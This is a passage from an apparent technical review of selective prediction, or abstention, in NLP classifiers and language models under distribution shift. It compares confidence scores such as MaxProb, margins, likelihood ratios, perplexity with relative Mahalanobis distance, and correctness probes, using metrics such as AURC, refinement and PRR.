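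In-domain gains are mostly under one point. The two random forests gain more on natural language inference, but nearly all of their advantage comes from DNLI, where the right-or-wrong calibrator cut AURC from 7.36 to 3.88. There, the model's accuracy varies a lot with the label it predicts, and the calibrators use the predicted label as a feature.

Varshney and colleagues call the OOD improvement negligible, at 0.08 compared with 0.28 in-domain. The 0.28 is the gain from 10-run dropout on natural language inference (NLI). The only OOD average that matches 0.08 is for 30-run dropout on NLI, where AURC got worse, rising by 0.08. Neither figure is typical of the other tasks. Dropout lowered OOD AURC by about 2 points on question answering and 5 on duplicate detection, mostly because of one large improvement for the model trained on QQP (from 31.72 to 23.61). The right-or-wrong calibrator helped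 slightly more on OOD NLI data than in-domain.

The adversarial results are worse. Ten-run dropout raised AURC by 1.76 points on duplicates, and the number-predicting calibrator raised it by 1.27 on inference. The published paper is inconsistent about how general this is: Varshney and colleagues write in one place that most methods fail to match MaxProb on adversarial data and in another that all of them do worse. The appendix supports "most", since dropout and both random forests gained slightly on question answering. (The paper doesn't make clear which of its question-answering datasets count as adversarial.)

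The explanation offered for dropout's poor results is that the individual runs are already inaccurate on adversarial inputs, so combining them makes the confidence estimate worse. This is plausible because averaging removes errors that vary from run to run, but every run of a model that relies on word overlap will misclassify the same scrambled sentence. No method works well on the PAWS datasets. An AURC above 60 means that the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, is more than 60% on a task with only two labels.

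### Why the calibrator that reads the text does worst

The text-reading calibrator has the most information about the input but the worst results in most rows. Varshney and colleagues suggest that predicting correctness directly from text is harder because correctly and incorrectly answered examples usually have similar embeddings (the vectors with which a network represents its inputs). The random forests start with the first model's probabilities, which already contain a good deal of information about whether its answer is right.

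A 2020 experiment by Kamath and colleagues supports the second half of this explanation. When they removed all the softmax probabilities from their random-forest calibrator, leaving only the lengths of the passage and the answer, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6%. AURC rose to 26.41, much worse than the 20.54 of plain MaxProb. Without the first model's probabilities, a calibrator has to learn from scratch which inputs that model is likely to get wrong.

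What the text-reading calibrator learns in-domain may also not carry over to OOD questions, where its AURC was 60.3. Ranking answers at random gives an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, which averaged about 61% over the same five datasets for the SQuAD-trained model of the 2020 study. If the model used with the calibrator was about as accurate, the calibrator was hardly better than chance on these questions, although it had some value in-domain.

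The claim about embeddings is weaker. Zhang and colleagues improved a calibrator by adding the question-answering model's internal representations, and a selector by Dancette and colleagues that also used such representations comfortably beat MaxProb. Those representations come from the model whose errors the calibrator has to predict, while the text-reading calibrator is a separate network that uses its own representations.

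### Whether the two studies conflict

A lack of OOD training data can't be the main reason for the smaller gains in 2022. The 2022 calibrators were trained without OOD examples, while the main 2020 calibrator was trained with them. But the 2020 calibrator trained only on SQuAD still achieved most of the gain over MaxProb.

The composition of the test sets is a better explanation. Varshney and colleagues average their results over OOD datasets and don't mention mixing in in-domain examples, so they apparently scored each dataset alone. Kamath and colleagues had also found almost no difference between the calibrator and MaxProb on all-OOD test sets. The sizes of the gains are also consistent with this explanation. The right-or-wrong calibrator lowered AURC by 0.8 points from 46.7 on OOD questions alone, while the SQuAD-only calibrator of 2020 lowered it by 1.3 points from 20.5 on the half-and-half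 mixture.

Scoring each dataset separately leaves out comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where the calibrator had the most to correct. An operator who moves a system entirely to a new kind of text should therefore expect results similar to those from 2022. There is more reason to train a calibrator, even without out-of-distribution data, when users send a mix of familiar and unfamiliar text.

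This reconciliation is based on question answering, the only task the two studies share. Neither study tested calibrators on a mix of in-domain and OOD examples for inference or duplicate detection, so it is a guess that a calibrator would help on those tasks as it did on question answering. The 2022 study also does not show how much more known OOD data would help, because none of its calibrators used any.

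On question answering, 30 runs with dropout lowered AURC by 2.2 points on the mixture in 2020 and by 2.4 points on OOD data alone in 2022, so the benefit of dropout doesn't seem to depend on mixing. Some of that benefit may come from higher accuracy rather than better abstention. Varshney and colleagues attribute the advantage of 30 runs over 10 to a more accurate combined output, and higher accuracy lowers AURC even if abstention doesn't improve.

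### What AURC leaves out

*On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) shows how badly this mixing of accuracy and ranking can mislead. Its argument uses the area under a precision-recall curve but applies equally to AURC. In the paper's example, classifier A gets six of ten inputs right. Its score ranks four right answers first, followed by three wrong, one right, one wrong and one right. Classifier B gets nine of ten right, but its only error has the third-highest score.

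| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, which is also the AURC of a random order | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AURC | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Pairs in which a wrong answer outranks a right one | 7 of 24 | 7 of 9 |
| Reversed pair proportion | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Refinement | 0.71 | 0.22 |

B has the better AURC, even though its score is worse than random and A's is much better than random. An operator choosing a whole system might reasonably prefer B, but a researcher who used AURC to choose between the scores would pick the wrong one.

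The reversed pair proportion comes from Xin and colleagues, who counted the pairs in the wrong order and divided by the square of the number of examples. Gu and Hopkins point out that this doesn't solve the problem, since A and B come out equal. They divide instead by the largest number of pairs that could be in the wrong order. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right and $\tau$ pairs are in the wrong order (this $\tau$ is a count, not a threshold), refinement is

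$$\mathrm{refinement} = 1 - \frac{\tau}{c\,(n-c)}.$$

Refinement is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for the worst possible one and 0.5 on average for a random one, regardless of accuracy. It equals AUROC except in how it treats ties. The formula counts a tied pair as correctly ordered, so a score that gave every answer the same confidence would have a refinement of 1.

Xin and colleagues also used wrongly ordered pairs to train the model. Their method, error regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

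$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{\text{right } i,\ \text{wrong } j} \max\bigl(0,\ s(x_j) - s(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

Each pair in which a wrong answer outscores a right one adds the square of the score difference to the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the labels right. The pairs come from one small batch of training examples, so larger batches allow more comparisons, and a batch of one has no penalty.

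Gu and Hopkins compared error regularisation, dropout and several other methods with MaxProb on six classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They tuned each method's settings and trained every BERT-base model ten times from different random starts. Results varied so much between starts that plots showed no clear winner. They concluded overall that MaxProb remains a strong baseline and that dropout improves on it significantly across several tasks.

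These results are better evidence for dropout than the AURC figures from 2022, because the predictions came from the ordinary model and only the confidence scores used the extra runs. The variation between starts is also a reason to give little weight to differences like 0.28 or 0.08, for which Varshney and colleagues report no spread. But the team deliberately left out domain shift and used in-domain test data for all six tasks, so these results don't establish that dropout ranks answers better on shifted text.

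Normalised AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed, is another correction for accuracy. It places a score between the perfect ranking (0) and a random one (1):

$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

It is 0.37 for classifier A and 1.48 for B. AURC, NAURC and refinement do not test a threshold chosen in advance.

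### Margins between the top two classes

Some researchers have designed scores specifically for shifted inputs, without labelled OOD examples. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, start from a weakness of MaxProb. If a classifier's logits in descending order are $z^{(1)} \ge z^{(2)} \ge \dots \ge z^{(K)}$, MaxProb can be written in terms of the gaps between the first and the rest:

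$$\mathrm{MaxProb} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\ge 2} e^{-(z^{(1)} - z^{(j)})}}.$$

Rescaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change how MaxProb ranks inputs because it changes how much the smaller gaps between the top logit and the others count. Suppose a model has four classes. For one input, the top logit is 2 above the second and far above the other two. For another input, it is 3 above all three others. MaxProb is 0.88 for the first input and 0.87 for the second. Doubling every logit changes these values to 0.98 and 0.99, which reverses the order. No scale is inherently the right one, so part of MaxProb's ranking depends on how large the logits grew in training.

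Liang and colleagues propose using the gap between the top two classes directly. Their confidence margin is

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}.$$

A second version, the geometric margin, first converts each logit into a distance. If $h(x)$ is the network's last internal representation of the input, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the final layer's weights and offset for class $j$, then

$$d_j = \frac{w_j^{\top} h(x) + b_j}{\lVert w_j \rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{geo}}(x) = d^{(1)} - d^{(2)},$$

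where $d^{(1)}$ and $d^{(2)}$ are the two largest distances. Rescaling the logits leaves the ranking by either margin unchanged. Neither needs training data or extra runs, though the geometric margin needs the weights of the final layer. An operator would still need labelled examples to set a threshold, and the paper leaves that step to future work.

In a two-dimensional example with four classes, the geometric margin rejects points near the boundaries between classes, while MaxProb rejects points near the centre. Small random displacements push points just across a boundary, where the margin rejects them. With large displacements, the classes mix thoroughly and the margin loses its advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this case less worrying because nobody would deploy a classifier that inaccurate. But an operator without labels from the new data may not know that accuracy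 has fallen so far.

The margins can help a great deal on images. With a strong ImageNet classifier and a test set of ordinary images, corrupted images and images of unknown classes, the confidence margin had an AURC of 5.43, compared with 6.56 for MaxProb. The difference was much larger among the most confident answers, which matter most to an operator with a strict target risk. Over the first 10% of coverage, the average risk was 0.34% with the margin and 5.21% with MaxProb. The full AURC partly hides this difference because it weights every level of coverage equally.

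These experiments use only Amazon reviews. The classifier predicts one of five ratings, and the shifted reviews come from users who are not in the training data. On 46,950 in-domain and 100,050 shifted reviews combined, AURC was 14.0 with MaxProb, 14.2 with the confidence margin and 14.6 with the geometric margin. Over the first 10% of coverage, the margins did slightly better (1.83 and 1.86, compared with 1.88 for MaxProb).

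The number of classes may be part of the reason. ImageNet has a thousand, so MaxProb adds up many small gaps that the confidence margin leaves out. With two classes there is only one gap, so the two methods always give the same ranking, and switching to the confidence margin cannot help a two-label task such as duplicate detection. The number of classes isn't a full explanation, since the confidence margin also roughly tied with MaxProb on wildlife photographs with 178 classes. The shift between reviewers is also mild, raising MaxProb's AURC only from 12.3 to 14.0, which leaves less to correct than a move from Wikipedia to quiz questions would.

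### Likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive a score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of the inputs it gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The best possible score is then the ratio

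$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

or anything that puts the inputs in the same order. Of all the rules that discard the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion more familiarly: if the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the odds that it is right about $x$ are $\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated MaxProb would already do this.

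Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate them from training examples, sorted by whether the classifier got them right. One version, Δ-KNN, compares distances in the network's internal representation. If $u_k(x)$ is the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified examples, and $v_k(x)$ the same distance among the misclassified ones, then

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = \log v_k(x) - \log u_k(x).$$

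An input gets a high score if it is close to past successes and far from past errors. In practice, the score uses log distances averaged over the $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k$ between 25 and 50.

The other version, Δ-MDS, fits bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the two groups. Writing $\mu_i$ for the average representation of class $i$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance that the classes share, it calculates

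$$D(x;\mu,\Sigma) = \max_i\, -\bigl(h(x)-\mu_i\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_i\bigr)$$

once with the values for correctly classified examples and once with those for misclassified ones, and subtracts the second result from the first. Either score can also be added to MaxProb or to the confidence margin, with a weight that keeps one from swamping the other.

Unlike margins, these scores require access to the network's internals and labelled in-domain examples, including enough errors to show what the network's errors look like. They don't need many examples, though. On ImageNet, Δ-KNN combined with the margin had an AURC of 3.98 with all the labelled data and 4.58 with 1% of it, compared with 4.83 for the margin alone. With about one image per class, the combination only matched the margin alone.

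The lemma concerns the right and wrong answers on the data that the system receives, but the estimates come from training data. If a shift produces errors in a region where the classifier used to be reliable, the ratio will still be high there, and wrong answers will get high confidence scores. In results so far, how often this happens depends on the kind of data. The table gives AURC on test sets that mix in-domain and shifted examples, except for the original ImageNet. The last column shows the best combination of a distance score with MaxProb or the margin.

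| Data | Source | MaxProb | Confidence margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: ImageNet and six variants, average | Heng and Soh | 8.43 | 5.67 | 5.01 |
| Images: ImageNet and three variants, average | Heng and Soh | 5.43 | 4.11 | 3.86 |
| Images: wildlife photographs | Liang and colleagues | 10.1 | 10.0 | – |
| Text: Amazon reviews | Liang and colleagues | 14.0 | 14.2 | – |
| Text: Amazon reviews | Heng and Soh | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

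On the first set of images, the best combination lowers MaxProb's AURC by about 40%. On text, it lowers it by only about 2%, and neither distance score beats MaxProb by itself (14.4 for Δ-MDS and 14.2 for Δ-KNN). NAURC also falls only slightly, from 0.401 to 0.387. Heng and Soh describe their methods as consistently better than existing ones, but on text this is true of only some of the combinations.

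Distance from the training data is a poor score on reviews when it ignores whether the classifier was right. A plain nearest-neighbour score had an AURC of 21.3 in the same test, far worse than MaxProb, and Liang and colleagues got a similar 20.1. Separating the neighbours into successes and errors makes the score much better, which supports the basic idea of the likelihood ratio, although the result is only about as good as MaxProb.

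Both text results come from one dataset with five labels and a mild shift, and the later experiment uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as its classifier. Heng and Soh leave large language models to future work. Anyone applying their ratio to free text would first have to decide which generated answers count as correct. The Amazon results also give little reason to expect a large improvement from distances alone.

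## Studies of text generation and large language models

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so MaxProb reflects a comparison of all the answers it could give. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and could write almost anything. Given an input $x$, the probability of a whole output $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

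This sequence probability is the nearest equivalent of MaxProb, but it also depends on length and wording. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81, and a ten-token answer with the same meaning scores 0.35. Taking the $T$-th root removes this effect, so that both score 0.9. (Perplexity is one divided by this normalised probability, so low perplexity means high confidence.)

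Taking the root of an answer's probability to adjust for length does not account for different wordings of the same answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compare this problem to a multiple-choice test in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model would split its probability between them. If it gives 0.4 to each of two phrasings of the right answer and 0.2 to a wrong one, its answer scores only 0.4, even though the two phrasings together have a probability of 0.8. They ran tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When the models chose from the options, MaxProb was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in more accurate models. When the options were removed and the models wrote their own answers, perplexity was a poor guide to correctness and did not improve in the same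 way.

Errors are also harder to define in generated text. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sentence can have several equally good translations, and a summary can be partly right. Selective risk requires each output to be marked right or wrong, so some researchers impose a cut-off. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as correct if its overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.7. Others keep the graded scores and report the average quality of the outputs that remain after abstention.

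### Combining perplexity with distance from the training data

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied abstention in summarisation and English-French translation. They fine-tuned a pretrained summariser, PEGASUS, on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with short summaries, and tested it on other news articles, including some from CNN and the Daily Mail, as well as Reddit stories and chat dialogues. They trained their translation model on WMT15, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on out-of-distribution inputs including legal, medical and IT texts, subtitles, passages from the Koran and Reddit comments.

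Perplexity did not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC for separating unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones was 0.424, below the 0.5 of a random guess, because the summariser tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar articles. In translation, its AUROC was below 0.5 on six of nine test sets.

Perplexity also predicted quality less well on out-of-distribution inputs. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For summaries, τ between perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles, 0.186 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on dialogues. Raters saw only 100 summaries from each source, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, so the true values for Reddit stories and dialogues could easily be zero. In translation,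 τ fell less, from 0.309 in-domain to about 0.22 on medical texts, IT texts, subtitles and the Koran.

Their alternative score measures how far an input or output lies from the training data. They average the encoder's final-layer vectors over the input tokens to get one vector $z$, and do the same with the decoder's vectors for the output. They then fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the training examples' vectors and compute the Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to this Gaussian, $\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma)$. Heng and Soh also used this distance for classifiers.

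A second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, describes text in general. The final score is the relative distance

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma)-\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0),$$

which is high when a text looks more like general text than like the training data.

The second Gaussian requires background data. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 documents from the web collection C4 for summarisation and 100,000 sentence pairs from another web collection, ParaCrawl, for translation. The background data needs no reference summaries or translations, because the output version uses the model's own outputs. This makes it much easier to obtain than the 2,000 labelled OOD questions that Kamath and colleagues required. The choice of background data also seems to matter little. Replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 changed the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.954 for detecting the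 Koran and from 0.840 to 0.811 for detecting medical texts.

To combine the two scores, they convert each to a percentile rank over the test inputs and add the ranks. The system abstains on the inputs with the highest sums. They also trained a linear regression on a random tenth of the data to predict quality, which requires reference outputs. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and output quality, measured by human ratings for summaries and by BLEURT, an automatic metric, for translations. For RMD, the table uses the output version for summaries and the input version for translations.

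| Score | Summaries, in-domain | Summaries, all sources | Translations, in-domain | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |
| Best separate quality model | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

On in-domain inputs, the combined score is about as good as perplexity. When inputs from all sources are pooled, it is clearly better than perplexity and also beats separate models that estimate quality, which need much more compute. At almost every abstention rate, the outputs kept using the combined score had the highest average quality. The summariser dropped Reddit stories and dialogues first and kept nearly all the news articles until it was abstaining on about 30% of inputs.

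In translation, much of the gain comes from ranking texts from one source against texts from another, as with Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Adding the distance to perplexity lowered τ from 0.222 to 0.161 within the Koran passages and from 0.225 to 0.154 within the IT texts, so someone who used this translator only for IT manuals would do better with perplexity alone. In summarisation, by contrast, adding the distance raised τ from 0.186 to 0.350 within the CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.068 to 0.237 within the dialogues, though these figures come from the small human-rated samples.

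The method that best detected unfamiliar text was worse than RMD at predicting quality. A logistic regression trained to tell in-domain outputs from background ones scored 0.989 at detecting the CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 0.958 for RMD, but its τ with quality across all the summaries was 0.213, against 0.385 for RMD. The classifier gave near and far sources similar scores, while RMD placed the news articles between the in-domain and far sources. RMD's ordering matched the quality ratings, which averaged 0.62 out of 1 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, close to the 0.70 for BBC articles and well above the 0.38 for dialogues. Detection and quality also differed in translation, where no method identified legal texts as OOD, yet the model translated them better than its in-domain test sentences.

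All of these results concern ranking. With a fixed threshold on the sum of ranks, the same article could pass on one day and fail on another, because its percentile depends on what else is in the batch. A system that answers one request at a time would need a fixed reference list, and its threshold would depend on the mix of inputs in that list.

### Predicting correctness on other tasks

Large language models can also learn to predict whether their own answers will be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model to do this from the question alone, training it on how many of 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question were right. They tested it on arithmetic, guessing the missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and trained a second version on all of these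 tasks except GSM8K. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Test data | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
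| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. On LAMBADA, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor because it gave almost every passage a low score. A threshold chosen on trivia would probably have made the system abstain on most of LAMBADA, including passages it could complete. Kamath and colleagues found the opposite problem, overconfidence, on unfamiliar questions. On GSM8K, the wider training improved the ranking but changed the predictor from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so more varied training does not necessarily make a threshold safer.

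The same researchers also asked models whether their own answers were true, and measured how often the answers were right when the model gave "true" a probability above 0.5. These answers were right much more often than the models' answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers did not choose this fixed threshold to meet a target risk, unlike later work that states thresholds in prompts or certifies them.

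Kapoor and colleagues used open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and trained predictors of answer correctness on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmark datasets. A probe that left the language model unchanged beat the simpler scores on multiple-choice MMLU, but good results on written answers also required adjusting the model's weights. They report that about 1,000 graded answers are enough to beat the simpler scores, and that the predictors carry over to new question types and tasks.

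The simpler scores included asking the model for a percentage confidence or a true-or-false verdict on its answer. Both ranked answers worse than the weakest fine-tuned predictor did. Another baseline sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning with a second model, and used the probability of the group nearest to the given answer. Grouping by meaning directly addresses the problem of one answer having many wordings, but it takes ten generations and many comparisons per question. The models tested are now old, so the weak results for stated confidence may not apply to current ones.

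Kapoor and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model close to the original. The penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely changed the ranking, raising AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a pretrained model

Researchers can check whether an input is OOD for a model trained only on SQuAD, but not for a language model whose pretraining data is unknown. For such models, they instead compare test inputs with a smaller, known dataset. Ren and colleagues used the fine-tuning data, and supported their division into near and far sources by counting shared word sequences. The overlap with the BBC training articles was 7.3% for new BBC articles, 6.2% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 1.2% for one set of dialogues. In the 2022 trivia study, the comparison dataset was the correctness predictor's training data.

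An input can therefore differ from the confidence predictor's training data but resemble the language model's pretraining data. The 52-billion-parameter model's pretraining data may well have included a great deal of arithmetic and Python, although its predictor was trained only on trivia. Accuracy can then be high while confidence is low, which may explain some of the underconfidence. Cross-dataset tests can also overstate accuracy on new questions from users, because the model may have memorised answers to benchmark questions that were in its pretraining data.

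*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between testing a probe on a new dataset in the same domain, such as another set of factual questions, and testing it in a different domain, such as mathematics for a probe trained on facts. Probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially within mathematics, but only inconsistently to different domains. This fits the finding of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that probes trained on trivia worked on other knowledge datasets.

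### How well probes keep their ranking

Recent studies disagree about how much ranking ability probes lose even within one domain. In *ICR Probe* (2025), each probe was trained on one dataset and scored answers from another. Average AUROC fell by 8.6% for the paper's own probe, which tracks how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer, and by 10.2% and 11.7% for two older probes, SAPLMA and SEP. These losses look small partly because a random score already has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a fall of 8.6% from 0.80 leaves 0.73, which removes nearly a quarter of the advantage over chance. On its worst unseen dataset, the new probe had an AUROC of about 0.66, meaning that it ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of pairs.

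*DUD* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a probe meant to detect conflict between a model's stored knowledge and the information in its prompt. On the open model Qwen2.5, the probe's in-domain AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets, and the paper describes its results on unseen datasets as competitive with in-domain training. It concludes that the signal is the same across different kinds of language model. The evidence for this broad claim is limited to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and the datasets all test knowledge, so the shifts between them are near shifts by the distinction above.

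But probes can fail under near shifts too. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) tested probes that read a single layer of Llama 2 or Mistral. Probes trained on one multiple-choice dataset did poorly on others, and so did probes trained on short-answer questions, possibly because they had learned peculiarities of their training dataset. The choice of features may explain part of the disagreement. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared many probe designs and found that raw internal features did surprisingly well in-domain, while more structured features held up better under shift.

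*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) provides the most systematic evidence against relying on probes, since it varies both the degree of shift and how answers are graded. It measures ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. PRR equals one minus NAURC for right-or-wrong answers and a full curve, but unlike NAURC it also works with graded quality. The SAPLMA probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B had a PRR of 0.68 in-distribution and between 0.31 and 0.55 under shift. This was one of the milder declines, and the paper concludes that probes largely fail to generalise.

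The paper also shows that as the shift grows, the internal representations of good and bad answers overlap more, so the probe becomes worse at ranking good answers above bad ones. On long outputs, probes looked much more robust when a language model graded the answers in both training and testing than when an automatic consistency measure did. A developer who reads that a probe generalises therefore needs to know who or what graded the answers.

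Stated confidence and sampling-based scores have no training set of their own to overfit, but how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones still varies between datasets. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Chen and colleagues tested it on OPT-2.7B, a small open model, and found an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.68 on SQuAD.

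### Automatically designed scores

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) had language models invent confidence scores, written as short Python programs. In each round, a model received some earlier programs and their results, then wrote new ones. Most runs lasted 500 rounds and began with sequence probability. The programs could use token probabilities and other internal values from Llama 3.1 8B.

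The search rewarded programs that separated true from false claims in one dataset, PopQA. The claims were short, averaging 10 to 25 tokens. The best programs were significantly better than sequence probability on six of nine claim datasets and tied with it on one. Eight of the nine datasets were not used in the search, so this is good evidence that the programs transfer between datasets within the same task.

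Seleznyov and colleagues then used 13 of these programs, unchanged, for selective prediction on question answering, mathematics, summarisation and translation. They measured PRR over the first half of the rejections. Sequence probability averaged 54.4 out of a possible 100. Ten of the 13 programs scored lower, two tied with it, and one reached 54.5. Losses were under one point for the five programs that Claude models wrote and up to four points for those from gpt-oss-120B. Performance on claims did not predict performance on these tasks. Of the five Claude programs, the best on claims scored 54.3 and the worst on claims scored 54.5.

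Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that a search based on true-or-false labels misses the finer differences in quality that selective prediction requires. Their results by dataset don't fit this explanation well. One gpt-oss program, which gives more weight to later tokens, fell furthest behind sequence probability on bAbI (67.7 against 79.1), where answers are either right or wrong. It was slightly ahead on all four translation sets, where quality is graded. Answer length doesn't fully explain the results either, since several Claude programs were slightly ahead on GSM8K, which has the longest answers. Whatever the cause, the problem was the change of task. When the team ran the search on question answering and summarisation instead, the resulting programs averaged 54.6, level with the best existing method.

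### Adapting a model to one task

Chen and colleagues' method, ASPIRE, assumes that the developer has labelled data from the task itself. It keeps the language model fixed and learns two short sequences of vectors, called soft prompts, that go into its input. The first makes the model better at the task. The model then generates ten likely answers to each training question, and an automatic comparison with the reference marks them right or wrong. The second soft prompt learns from these marks to judge answers. The confidence score combines the normalised probability of the answer with the learned probability that it is correct:

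$$s(x)=(1-\alpha)\,\log p(y\mid x)^{1/T}+\alpha\,\log P(\text{correct}\mid x,y),\qquad \alpha=0.25.$$

The table shows results for OPT-2.7B in percentages. AUACC is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, so it is about 100 minus AURC, and higher is better.

| Model and score | Measure | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Accuracy | 60.7 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| Adapted model | Accuracy | 80.5 | 29.2 | 83.3 |
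| Original model, perplexity | AUACC | 75.3 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| Adapted model, perplexity | AUACC | 90.8 | 53.6 | 92.9 |
| Adapted model, ASPIRE | AUACC | 92.6 | 55.1 | 94.7 |
| Original model, perplexity | AUROC | 70.2 | 78.9 | 57.2 |
| Adapted model, perplexity | AUROC | 74.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| Adapted model, ASPIRE | AUROC | 80.3 | 84.4 | 82.6 |

Most of the improvement in AUACC comes from the first step, which also raises accuracy. On SQuAD, it accounts for 52 of the 54 points. The learned judgement adds less than two points of AUACC on each dataset, but it does improve the ranking, adding between three and seven points of AUROC. Chen and colleagues also report that the adapted model did better than OPT-30B, which is about ten times larger. But they tested OPT-30B only by prompting it to judge its own answers, a method that ranked answers barely better than chance on CoQA, and they give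 no perplexity results for it.

ASPIRE trains on 50,000 examples by default. With 2,000 examples, its AUROC on CoQA was 73.7, slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs no training and scored 71.0 on the original model. With 1,000 examples, ASPIRE's AUROC fell to 67.0, although its AUACC was still higher than semantic entropy's because training had made the model more accurate.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested each soft prompt on the same dataset, so these figures show how much training on target data helps when there is no shift. They transferred only the method's settings, including $\alpha$, which they chose on TriviaQA and used unchanged on CoQA and SQuAD.

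## What can be guaranteed about a threshold on shifted data

Chen and colleagues had labelled data from the task their system would face. With such data, an operator can also choose a threshold certified to keep selective risk below the target with a stated probability. When the labelled data come from a different distribution, certification requires assumptions about the shift, and unlabelled data from the new distribution cannot fully confirm them.

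### Certification without shift

Suppose the target risk is 5% and the calibration examples come from the same distribution as future inputs. At some fixed threshold, the system answers $n$ of these examples and gets $k$ wrong. If the true selective risk is $r$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\, r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}.$$

This chance falls as $r$ rises. Let $b$ be the value of $r$ at which it equals $\delta$, a small probability that the operator chooses. If the true risk were above $b$, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than $\delta$. Therefore $b$ is an upper bound on the risk with confidence $1-\delta$. The threshold passes if $b$ is no higher than the target.

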